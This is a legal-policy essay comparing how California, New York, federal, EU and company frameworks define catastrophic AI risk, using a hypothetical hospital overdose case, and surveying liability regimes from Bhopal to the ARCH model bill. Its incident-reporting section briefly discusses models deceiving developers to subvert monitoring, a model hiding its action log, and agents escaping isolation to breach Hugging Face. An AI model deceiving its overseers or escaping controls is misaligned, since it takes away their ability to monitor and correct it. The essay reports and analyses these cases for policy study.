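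On the other reading, a court would imagine a human who did the same thing with the same information and apparent aims. A pharmacist who mistook micrograms for milligrams would not be a murderer, so the hospital deaths would fall outside the definition. Suppose instead that the model's log shows it calculated that the doses would be fatal and sent the orders anyway, because its instructions were to clear the queue by midnight. A pharmacist who did that would be guilty of murder, so the overdose would count as catastrophic, even though the number of deaths is the same in both cases.

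Both readings give the same result for the driverless lorry in the earlier example, because the system correctly predicted that it would kill the workers. They differ mainly over accidents, which seem to be the subject of the findings about malfunctions.

A court that chose the second reading would still need a way to attribute a mental state to the model. Ashton's definitions would exclude the accident, because the model did not predict the deaths. Ayres and Balkin's presumption would include it, because a fatal overdose is a foreseeable result of misreading a unit. Under that presumption, the two readings would give almost the same results.

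The first reading fits the Act's stated purposes, but the second fits its wording better, because "the crime of murder" requires malice. SB 53 does not specify which applies. Only the state's attorney general can sue for its civil penalties, so a test case would probably have to come from that office or from a fired whistleblower. Every year, starting by 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the Act's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but the Act does not require it to review the definition of "catastrophic risk".

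The hospital accident could reasonably be left out, since medical and product-safety rules already apply to it and SB 53 does not displace them. A legislature might also want to spare a small office from reports of every ordinary software fault, though the threshold already prevents most of these reports because very few software faults kill more than 50 people in one incident.

### The earlier wording: intent, recklessness or gross negligence

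SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a broader bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 concerned "critical harm", which included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model acting with limited human oversight. The model's conduct had to be something that would be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human did it. The bill also covered other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity, with no mental element.

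This wording refers to crimes by their mental element, so it covers manslaughter and other negligent killings as well as murder. It also makes the mental element harder to ignore altogether. To apply the wording to the hospital, a court would have to decide whether a human who made the same mistake would have been grossly negligent.

Prosecutors sometimes bring such cases. In 2022 a Tennessee jury convicted RaDonda Vaught, a nurse, of criminally negligent homicide after she gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative. An isolated slip is usually not a crime. But if the model had ignored an alert that the dose was a thousand times too high, its conduct would look much more like gross negligence than if the unit was hard to read.

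Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected, among other things, that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or for critical decisions, such as those in a hospital. SB 53 has no special rule for such settings either.

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to put its recommendations into law. Legislators narrowed this bill too in response to opponents' concerns. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), they removed a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. They also merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

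An early version of New York's RAISE Act, Senate bill S. 6953-A, defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon or a model's own conduct. The model's conduct counted only if it would be a crime that "requires intent, recklessness, or gross negligence" if a human committed it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 kept this phrase. New York's penal law calls its lowest mental element "criminal negligence", so lawyers could have argued about whether "gross negligence" meant the same thing.

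The definition also had a stronger legal effect in S. 6953-A than it has in SB 53. S. 6953-A prohibited developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report.

The legislature later replaced the 2025 text with an amended version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which uses SB 53's definition almost word for word. The amendment lowered the threshold from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50, but it also removed the reference to recklessness and gross negligence, leaving only cyberattacks and the same four crimes. The amended law is therefore probably narrower than the original for an accident like the one in the hospital. It requires reports within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Mondaq reported in *New York Finalizes RAISE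 Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026) that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois also has a frontier safety measure, SB 315. Sponsors of a federal bill have grouped it with the California and New York laws. A separate Illinois bill, SB 3444, concerns developers' liability.

### The federal bills

The Republican representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed the federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was one of the original cosponsors. The definition of catastrophic risk in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) closely follows SB 53 but adds cyber weapons to the first item in the list. Its version of the clause covers conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if such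 conduct is committed by an individual".

In a state law, "murder" presumably means murder under that state's own code. The federal bill doesn't specify whose definition applies, and states differ on which killings are murder and which are manslaughter. Whether a reckless killing counts as murder under the bill might therefore depend on which law a court chose.

The definition matters much more in this bill than in SB 53, because the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose that the morning after the deaths, hospitals in other states are still using the model and it is still misreading units. If the clause requires a mental state by analogy, the risk of further deaths from the same error would not count as catastrophic, and the Secretary could not use the emergency power. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office describes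 this power as the only way a federal body could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Regulators could still act on other grounds, such as the rules for medical devices.

The bill would also require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to judge whether their precautions are adequate. Precautions would be adequate if the model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. On the narrow reading, an assessor could count every life the hospital model was expected to save but leave the risk of a mass dosing error out of the comparison.

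The bill considers a person's state of mind in its penalties for violating an emergency order. A developer that violates an order would face civil penalties of up to $10 million a day, but a wilful violation would be a crime. This is easier to justify than the reference to murder, because the state would be punishing someone for defying an order.

Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* relays an October 2026 Politico report that the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

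The reported list has no "if committed by a human" clause, so a court would not have to interpret that clause. But removing it narrows the definition, because the hospital deaths fall outside the definition on any reading. They would fall outside it even if the model knew the doses were fatal, unless the model also evaded its developer's controls.

Anthropic had taken a slightly different position in June, when its *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) recommended a definition in line with SB 53 but gave priority to biological weapons, offensive cyber operations, loss of control and automated research that could worsen those dangers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early, private draft. CNA also reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

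| Text | Deaths or serious injuries | What a model's own conduct must amount to | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | A crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure | Vetoed in 2024 |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | 100 or more | A crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Replaced by the amended text |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | A cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion, theft or evading control | In force since January 2026 |
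| RAISE Act, amended | More than 50 | The same as SB 53 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | More than 50 | Nearly the same as SB 53 | Proposed in the House |
| Anthropic's draft, as reported | More than 50 | A cyberattack or evading control | Private draft |

The FRONTIER Act had 11 cosponsors by November 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), but its path to a vote was uncertain. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills that had cleared committee had reached the House floor. Any bill not passed by early January 2027 lapses when the new Congress begins.

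Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one and would require more incident reporting. They list no change to the definition of catastrophic risk. Senators from both parties were working on a separate bill in September, according to Semafor, but had not published the text.

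Some other federal proposals come closer to defining catastrophic harm by its results. Representative Ted Lieu plans a bill that would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems that cause certain catastrophic incidents. Representative Ro Khanna's planned bill would make it a crime against humanity to deploy AI models "that result in the destruction of civilian populations", according to Crowell & Moring's summary.

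That summary mentions no mental element for Khanna's crime. Without one, the crime would be very different from crimes against humanity under the Rome Statute, which require the perpetrator to know about an attack on civilians. Even if the final text also omits a mental element, federal courts usually read one into a serious crime. They would have less reason to do so for a shutdown order, because it is a precaution and doesn't convict anyone.

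### Incident reports and deceptive models

Intent also enters through the incidents developers must report. Under SB 53, these "critical safety incidents" include cases in which a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert" the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside an evaluation designed to produce it. The amended RAISE Act, the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework have nearly the same provision.

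A model can give a false account of its work by mistake, but it is hard to see how it could use deception to subvert monitoring without something like an aim. Suppose a developer finds that a model has deleted the log of its own actions. The model may have been hiding them or making room on a full disk. The developer could run copies of the model with plenty of free disk space, which is a version of the counterfactual test in the previous section. If the copies still delete the log, the full disk was probably not the reason. However, a developer in California has only 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so it may have to judge the model's aims before it can finish such tests.

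This trigger requires no injury. On the narrow reading of the murder clause, California could therefore require a report about a model that hid a log and hurt nobody, but not about the one that killed 200 patients. The difference is partly defensible, because deception may be the only early sign of a much worse problem, while hospitals and medical regulators would learn of the deaths anyway. Still, the office that collects these reports would miss an accident with four times as many deaths as its threshold.

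A report might come by another route, because SB 53 also covers "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" and does not define loss of control. A regulator could argue that a hospital has lost control of a model when the model sends out fatal orders that nobody is checking. But the hospital could have stopped the model at any time, so most people would say it failed to supervise the model.

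SB 53's loss-of-control trigger requires that someone be hurt, and the federal FRONTIER Act would drop that requirement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their isolation, but no deaths or injuries are known to have followed. SB 53's trigger therefore would not cover the breach, but the FRONTIER Act's probably would.

Another trigger in Anthropic's framework covers unauthorised changes to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, only if the changes are "deliberate" and "malicious". If an employee corrupted the hospital model's weights by accident, the developer would not have to report the change under this trigger, although it might have to report the resulting harm under another.

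### European and company definitions

The European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of several outcomes, such as a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, and one death is enough, so the 200 deaths would clearly qualify if the hospitals were in the EU.

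The Act has a separate term, "systemic risk", for the dangers of the most capable general-purpose models. It covers actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety and other interests that can spread at scale. This definition has no mental element either, and the recitals, which explain the Act's purposes, mention major accidents. The risk must be specific to the model's "high-impact capabilities".

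That condition could exclude the hospital accident for a reason unrelated to intent. The developer could argue that much simpler software can also misread a unit, so the risk is not specific to an advanced model. A regulator could reply that the hospitals stopped reviewing orders only because the model was so capable. The regulator's argument seems stronger, because an older program would probably not have been allowed to send the orders on its own.

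The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply, names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber operations; and harmful manipulation. The hospital accident falls under none of these, though signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including those to public health. If someone dies in a serious incident, signatories must report it within 10 days of learning that their model was involved. A developer could therefore have to report the accident even if it had never treated dosing errors as a systemic risk.

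European legislators considered purpose elsewhere in the Act. Its ban on manipulative AI covers certain techniques that have "the objective, or the effect," of materially distorting people's behaviour in a harmful way. A regulator can therefore use evidence of what the developer wanted, but does not need it if the effect is clear. Intent still plays some part in the ban, because the same provision uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative".

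AI companies' own thresholds mostly leave out intent but require far more deaths. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic used similar figures in its first *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), yet it has supported a legal threshold of only 50 people. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" rather than a death toll. At these levels, a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further precautions.

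These documents sort dangers mainly by what a model can do. OpenAI tracked biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind added manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Many of these categories are still based on scenarios that involve intent. For example, evaluators of a model's biological skills imagine somebody who wants to make a weapon. The hospital case involves no such person, and neither company's categories are designed to find a model that confuses units.

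### The hospital case under each definition

The table shows how each definition applies to the original version of the accident, in which the model misread the unit and did not predict the deaths. It assumes that the model is large enough and the hospitals are in the right place for each law to apply. The answers are a reading of the texts and are not settled law.

| Definition | Are the 200 deaths covered? | Reason |
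|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, critical harm | Possibly | A human's error might be grossly negligent, and the catch-all might apply |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text, critical harm | Possibly | A human's error might be grossly negligent |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | Yes on conduct alone, no by analogy | A human who made an honest mistake would not be a murderer |
| FRONTIER Act, catastrophic risk | Yes on conduct alone, no by analogy | The same clause, with no indication of whose murder law applies |
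| Anthropic's draft bill, as reported | No | No biological weapon, cyberattack or evasion of control |
| EU AI Act, serious incident | Yes | A malfunction led to deaths |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Probably | A major accident, if the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities |
| EU Code of Practice, four named risks | No | It is a dosing error, though signatories must still report the deaths |
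| OpenAI, severe harm (April 2025) | No | The threshold is thousands of people |
| Anthropic, catastrophic risk (2023) | No | The threshold is thousands of deaths |
| Google DeepMind, critical capability levels (September 2025) | No | No level concerns ordinary errors |

If the model had known that the doses were fatal, the deaths would meet the definitions in SB 53, the amended RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act on either reading. They would also fit the older bills more easily, since the model would be compared to a pharmacist who killed knowingly. The EU's definition of a serious incident would still apply.

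If 40 patients had died and no one else had been seriously injured, the accident would fall below every numerical threshold in the American laws and bills, even if the model had predicted the deaths. It would still count as a serious incident in Europe.

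## Who answers for mass deaths that nobody intended?

When a company's carelessness kills hundreds or thousands of people, the company usually pays money and hardly anyone goes to prison. How much it pays, and what the victims have to prove first, varies widely. Courts and legislatures developed several sets of liability rules for chemical plants, airliners and nuclear reactors, and legislators are now arguing over which of them suits AI developers.

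### Bhopal

Just after midnight on 3 December 1984, about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a poisonous chemical used to make pesticides, began escaping from a factory in Bhopal, India. Water had entered a storage tank and reacted with the chemical. The tank's refrigeration was off, and the flare tower meant to burn escaping gas was out of service. Union Carbide, the American company that owned just over half of the firm running the factory, has always blamed sabotage by a worker, while its critics blame poor maintenance and cost-cutting.

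Nobody knows how many people died. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and compensation officials accepted 5,295 death claims. Amnesty International estimates that between 7,000 and 10,000 people died within days and about 15,000 more over the next two decades. Families buried or cremated many of the dead before anyone counted them, and it is hard to tell which later deaths from lung disease the gas caused.

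Prosecutors first charged the Indian executives with culpable homicide, which carried up to ten years in prison. They had to prove that the accused knew their conduct was likely to cause death, a standard closer to what the Model Penal Code calls recklessness than to what it calls knowledge. In 1996 India's Supreme Court reduced the charge to causing death by negligence. The judges accepted that the plant might have been defective and badly run, but saw no evidence that the executives knew running it would probably kill people.

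The maximum sentence for the Bhopal leak fell to two years, the same as a careless driver faces for killing one pedestrian. In June 2010 a Bhopal court sentenced seven former executives to two years in prison and fined them about $2,100 each. They got bail the same day and appealed. Warren Anderson, Union Carbide's chairman at the time of the leak, had left India on bail in 1984 and never returned for trial.

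The Indian government sued for $3.3 billion on the victims' behalf but settled in 1989 for $470 million. Officials eventually accepted about 574,000 claims for death or injury, so the settlement came to roughly $820 per claim before interest. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused to reopen it.

### Why 346 deaths became a fraud case

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, software called MCAS responded to a single faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the plane's nose down. Nobody at Boeing wanted the planes to crash. The US Justice Department charged the company with conspiracy to defraud the United States.

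The victim of the fraud was the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides how much training pilots need before they fly a new model. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS. The agency then left the software out of its training report, and airlines' manuals didn't mention it. Prosecutors could prove intent to defraud without proving that anyone meant to harm a passenger or even foresaw a crash. A homicide charge would have faced a more basic obstacle, because federal manslaughter law applies only in places such as federal land and American ships, and both planes belonged to foreign airlines and crashed abroad.

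In 2021 Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion in return for a deferred prosecution. Most of the money went to airlines, and $500 million went to the victims' families. The Justice Department later decided that Boeing had broken the agreement, and in 2024 the company agreed to plead guilty, but a judge rejected the terms. The department then made a new deal worth about $1.1 billion, with no conviction. The judge criticised it but dismissed the case in November 2025, over many families' objections. The only employee to face trial, a former chief technical pilot, was acquitted in 2022.

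Prosecutors could charge Boeing with fraud because someone had lied. If Boeing had described MCAS honestly and the agency had approved it anyway, they would have had no such case, and the same people might have died. An AI developer that published its weak test results and then released the model would also be safe from such a charge. The civil claims did not depend on a lie. In 2021 Boeing accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash, and in return the families who were suing gave up punitive damages.

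### Convicting a company without a guilty director

Britain has a homicide offence designed for organisations. Under the older common law, a court could convict a company of manslaughter only if a senior person, the company's "directing mind", was personally guilty of it. The car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep, and managers had dismissed captains' requests for a warning light on the bridge. An official inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the prosecution collapsed in 1990 because no single director was culpable enough to be convicted of manslaughter.

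The Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007 dropped the search for a guilty director. A prosecutor must prove four things:

- The organisation owed the dead person a duty of care, for example as an employer or a supplier of goods.
- The way it managed or organised its activities caused the death.
- Its conduct fell "far below" what could reasonably be expected, which makes the breach gross.
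- The part played by senior management was a substantial element in the breach.

Jurors decide whether the organisation as a whole was grossly negligent, based on its conduct rather than anyone's thoughts. They must consider whether it broke health and safety law and how great a risk of death it created, and they may consider whether its culture encouraged people to ignore the rules. In the hospital case, a British jury could convict the developer for selling a model for drug orders without testing whether the model confused units, even if every engineer had assumed that somebody else was running the test.

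The penalty is a fine, sometimes with an order to fix the problem or publicise the conviction. Individuals cannot be guilty of the offence, even as accomplices, but the Act does not prevent separate charges against them. Most of the companies convicted so far have been small. The first, in 2011, was an engineering firm with eight employees whose geologist died when a trial pit collapsed on him. This record is disappointing because the law was prompted by a case against a ferry company, and a court could often find the directing mind of a very small firm under the old rule.

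The Act also excludes a public authority's duties in decisions about public policy, such as how to allocate money. If a minister's budget cut led to thousands of deaths, his department could not be convicted under the Act. Parliament had practical reasons, since juries are badly placed to set budgets, but the exclusion leaves most of the failed policies that historians argue about outside the Act.

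### Liability without fault

Manslaughter still requires somebody to have behaved badly, but civil law has long had a rule for activities so dangerous that they can kill people even when everyone is careful.

The rule comes from a case the House of Lords decided in 1868. John Rylands, a mill owner in Lancashire, had hired contractors to build a reservoir, and the water broke through disused mine shafts into Thomas Fletcher's colliery. Rylands had not known about the shafts, but the Lords held him liable because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped.

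American courts apply a similar rule to "abnormally dangerous" activities, of which blasting with explosives is the standard example. Under the American Law Institute's current definition, the activity must create a highly significant and foreseeable risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use. The rule covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a quarry owner is liable without proof of fault when his explosives break a neighbour's wall, but not when his lorry hits her car.

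Frontier AI fits this test badly in some respects. In 1990 a federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to a manufacturer whose chemical had leaked from a railway tank car, because ordinary care would have prevented the leak. Similarly, a maximum dose set in the hospital's software would have prevented the overdoses. Chatbots are also in common use. The argument for strict liability is stronger when a model escapes the best controls anyone knows how to build. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they see AI as socially useful.

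In 1986, after a gas leak in Delhi, India's Supreme Court held that a company engaged in a hazardous industry is absolutely liable for accidents, with none of the exceptions that the English rule allows. It also held that larger companies should pay more. Union Carbide settled before any court had applied the new rule to Bhopal.

Nuclear power has the most complete system of strict liability, set out in the Paris Convention of 1960, the Vienna Convention of 1963 and national laws. Under the two treaties, the operator of a reactor pays for an accident whether or not it was at fault. Victims cannot sue the supplier of a faulty valve, so they don't have to find out which supplier was to blame. In return for carrying all the liability, the operator usually gets a cap on the amount, and it must have insurance or other funds to pay up to that cap.

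The United States reached a similar result through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. An operator buys $500 million of insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, for a total of roughly $16 billion. An accident that did $100 billion of damage would leave about $84 billion uncovered, and victims would depend on Congress to pay the rest.

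Japan holds nuclear operators strictly liable for accidents, with no cap on compensation. After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in 2011, its owner, TEPCO, had to pay more than ten trillion yen in compensation, and stayed in business only because the government supported it. Three former executives stood trial for criminal negligence over the deaths of 44 people, many of them hospital patients who had to evacuate. The courts acquitted them because the judges were not convinced that the executives could have foreseen so large a tsunami.

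### The Illinois liability shield

The first serious proposal on liability for mass deaths caused by frontier models would have moved in the opposite direction. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced Illinois SB 3444 on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, as the bill was titled, would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" that it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause", provided the developer had published and followed a safety protocol before releasing the model and published a transparency report at the time of release.

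A developer could also qualify with its own similar protocol if it agreed to follow the European Union's requirements or let a federal agency evaluate its models. The bill listed what a protocol had to describe, such as tests, thresholds and precautions, but set no minimum quality for any of them. A developer also would not lose the shield by ignoring its protocol after the release.

SB 3444 defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, caused through a weapon of mass destruction or the model's own conduct. That conduct had to be a crime requiring "intent, recklessness, or negligence" if a human had done it. This definition is broader than the one in California's SB 53. In a law about safety duties, a broader definition requires developers to prevent more kinds of disaster, but in SB 3444 it protects them by adding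 to the harms that families cannot sue over.

The results would be strange. If a developer carelessly releases the hospital model and 99 patients die, their families can sue for negligence. If 200 die and the model's error would count as criminal negligence in a human, the shield protects the developer. If 200 die from a lesser error, the case falls outside the definition and the families can still sue. The developer would therefore want to argue that its model's error met the standard for criminal negligence.

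OpenAI supported the bill and said it wanted a consistent safety framework across the states (CBS News, *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*). Anthropic opposed the bill, which the company's Cesar Fernandez called a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic instead testified for SB 3261, which would have required independent audits and incident reports.

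SB 3444 appears to have stalled. CBS News' *Illinois Senate Democrats introduce bills to regulate artificial intelligence* reports that Cunningham was leading a package of eight other AI measures with two weeks of the session left. One of them, SB 315, covers transparency and audits. The legislature passed it in May, and ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the governor signed it on 6 July. Its name, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is easily confused with SB 3444's.

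### The ARCH model bill

In the same month, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, published the opposite proposal. Its *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH, is a template that any state could adopt. The act would declare frontier AI development an abnormally dangerous activity and make developers pay for catastrophic harm "without regard to fault, negligence, recklessness, or intent".

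The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design, or that the model had its own intent. If several frontier models contributed to the harm, each developer would be liable for the whole loss and could then recover shares from the others. A developer that released a model's weights for anyone to use would be liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes for five years. Hospitals, other deployers and ordinary users would be exempt from liability under ARCH, but not under other laws.

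The definition of catastrophic harm lists no crimes and requires no particular state of mind. It covers the deaths of at least 100 people, substantial injury or illness in at least 500, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Most unusually, the deaths may come from a single event or from "the cumulative operation" of one developer's models over any twelve months.

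If the hospital model kills two patients a week, it causes 104 deaths in a year and ARCH applies, even if no single incident killed more than a few people. If it kills one a week, it causes only 52 a year and stays outside the definition no matter how long this continues. But deaths caused by the developer's other models count towards the same total, so 48 deaths from a different product would bring the year's figure to 100.

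The 100-death threshold has some awkward effects. Until the hundredth death, the families of the first 99 victims would have to prove negligence or a defect under other laws. The hundredth death could then give all the families a claim without proof of fault. They might not know about one another, since no single office would be counting the deaths. The drafting also needs work, because several sections refer to a "high-capability AI model", a term the bill never defines.

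| | SB 3444 | ARCH |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of victims | 100 dead or seriously injured | 100 dead, or 500 substantially injured or ill |
| Deaths spread over time | Not mentioned | Counted over any twelve months |
| Careless developer | Protected, if it published and followed its documents | Liable |
| Careful developer | Protected on the same conditions | Liable |
| Reckless developer | Loses the protection | Liable |
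| Limit on compensation | Nothing to pay if protected | None |
| Status | Apparently stalled in 2026 | Template, with no known sponsor |

### California, Europe and Congress

California has already adopted one part of ARCH. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law creates no new liability, so a hospital patient's family would still have to prove negligence or a defective product. The developer could still dispute causation or argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

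The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, put on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but a court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, and the claim is probably right, the court can presume the defect or the causal link. The old directive let countries cap a manufacturer's total liability for identical defects at 70 million euros or more, and the new one does not. A manufacturer can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed that defence. The misread unit would almost certainly count as a discoverable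 defect.

US Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to her press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm by their AI agents. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. This makes the draft closer to ARCH than to a negligence rule.

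Senators have proposed other standards. Marsha Blackburn's March draft would allow claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's bill covers only hacking and would not help the hospital's patients. Its standard is roughly negligence. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agents could hack and failed to add reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*.

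The Trump administration also favours liability, but under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be liable for what they build. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that existing law makes them liable. Stanciuc quotes his warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026) cites a November Reuters report that Democrats, who had just won both chambers of Congress, were preparing bills that included company liability.

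### Would strict liability make developers more careful?

The case for strict liability is that a company takes fewer risks if it pays for all the harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, which Ayres and Balkin recommend for AI programs, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing for the deaths that still occur. It has no financial reason to look for a precaution that no court has yet required, or to sell the model to fewer hospitals. Calo replies that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. That took time, though, and there are still few settled norms for reasonable care with a frontier model.

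The argument for strict liability is strongest for mid-sized disasters and weakest for the largest ones, because a developer cannot lose more than it has. If a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $10 billion disaster by five percentage points, it saves $500 million on average, and a strictly liable developer worth $50 billion would pay for it. If the same precaution instead cuts the chance of a $1 trillion disaster by one in 2,000, it still saves $500 million on average. But the developer can lose only $50 billion, so its own average saving is $25 million and it has no financial reason to spend the $200 million.

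As a partial answer, Weil has proposed in his academic work that courts could award punitive damages for small accidents that nearly became enormous ones, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still has the money. A legislature could also require the precaution. Fines under current state laws are too small to make companies pay for the larger risk. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, puts the maximum fines at between $1 million and $3 million.

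Supporters of a shield argue instead that a company can be open about what goes wrong if it need not fear lawsuits. *The Stick, the Carrot and the Net* (2025), by the AI policy group ARI, describes immunity as a "carrot" that companies earn through audits and disclosure. SB 3444 was a poor version of this bargain, because it required no outside audit and withdrew protection from reckless developers. An engineer's written warning could prove recklessness, so managers would have a reason to discourage such warnings. Strict liability weakens that reason, since the company must compensate the families whether or not anyone wrote a warning.

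### Who could insure it?

A right to compensation is worth little if the developer goes bankrupt. ARCH doesn't require developers to carry insurance, and it sets no cap that would help an insurer price the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) begins its case for the bill with failures too large for any "victim, deployer, or insurer" to absorb. If that is right, developers could not insure against such failures.

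The nuclear system handles this problem with strict liability, compulsory insurance, shared contributions and a cap on liability. The shared contributions also give each reactor owner a reason to worry about the safety of the others' reactors. AI developers could set up a similar pool, but it would have only a handful of members, and a single flaw common to their models might hit several of them at once. A cap would also leave some victims unpaid and weaken the incentive to prevent disasters that exceed it. Still, compulsory insurance up to a realistic amount would do more for the hospital's patients than unlimited liability that a bankrupt company could not pay.

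Contracts also shift liability. One major AI provider's updated terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). A hospital that signed such terms might pay for an error it could not test for. ARCH would void clauses that make a customer cover a developer's liability under the bill. This seems right, though the developer might then pay for a hospital's decision to stop checking orders, since the bill lets it recover shares of the damages only from other developers. The families could still sue the hospital for negligence.

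### Proving what the model did

Without strict liability, a family must show what was wrong with the developer's tests or safeguards, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence. The Future of Life Institute exaggerates when it calls this burden impossible. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out in Axios that if a driverless car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone. A court could draw the same inference from a thousandfold overdose.

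Even under strict liability, plaintiffs must prove that the model caused the death. In the hospital, the drug orders would show it. But suppose that patients with a certain illness ask a chatbot for advice, and deaths from the illness rise from 100 a year to 150. The chatbot probably caused about 50 deaths. But the chance that it caused any particular one of the 150 is one in three, and a civil court normally requires more than one in two. All 150 families could lose, even if everyone agreed that there were 50 excess deaths.

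Courts could award each family a third of its loss. Some American states already do something similar when a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival. ARCH has no such rule, so its twelve-month count would work well for deaths that leave a record but badly for those that show up only in statistics.

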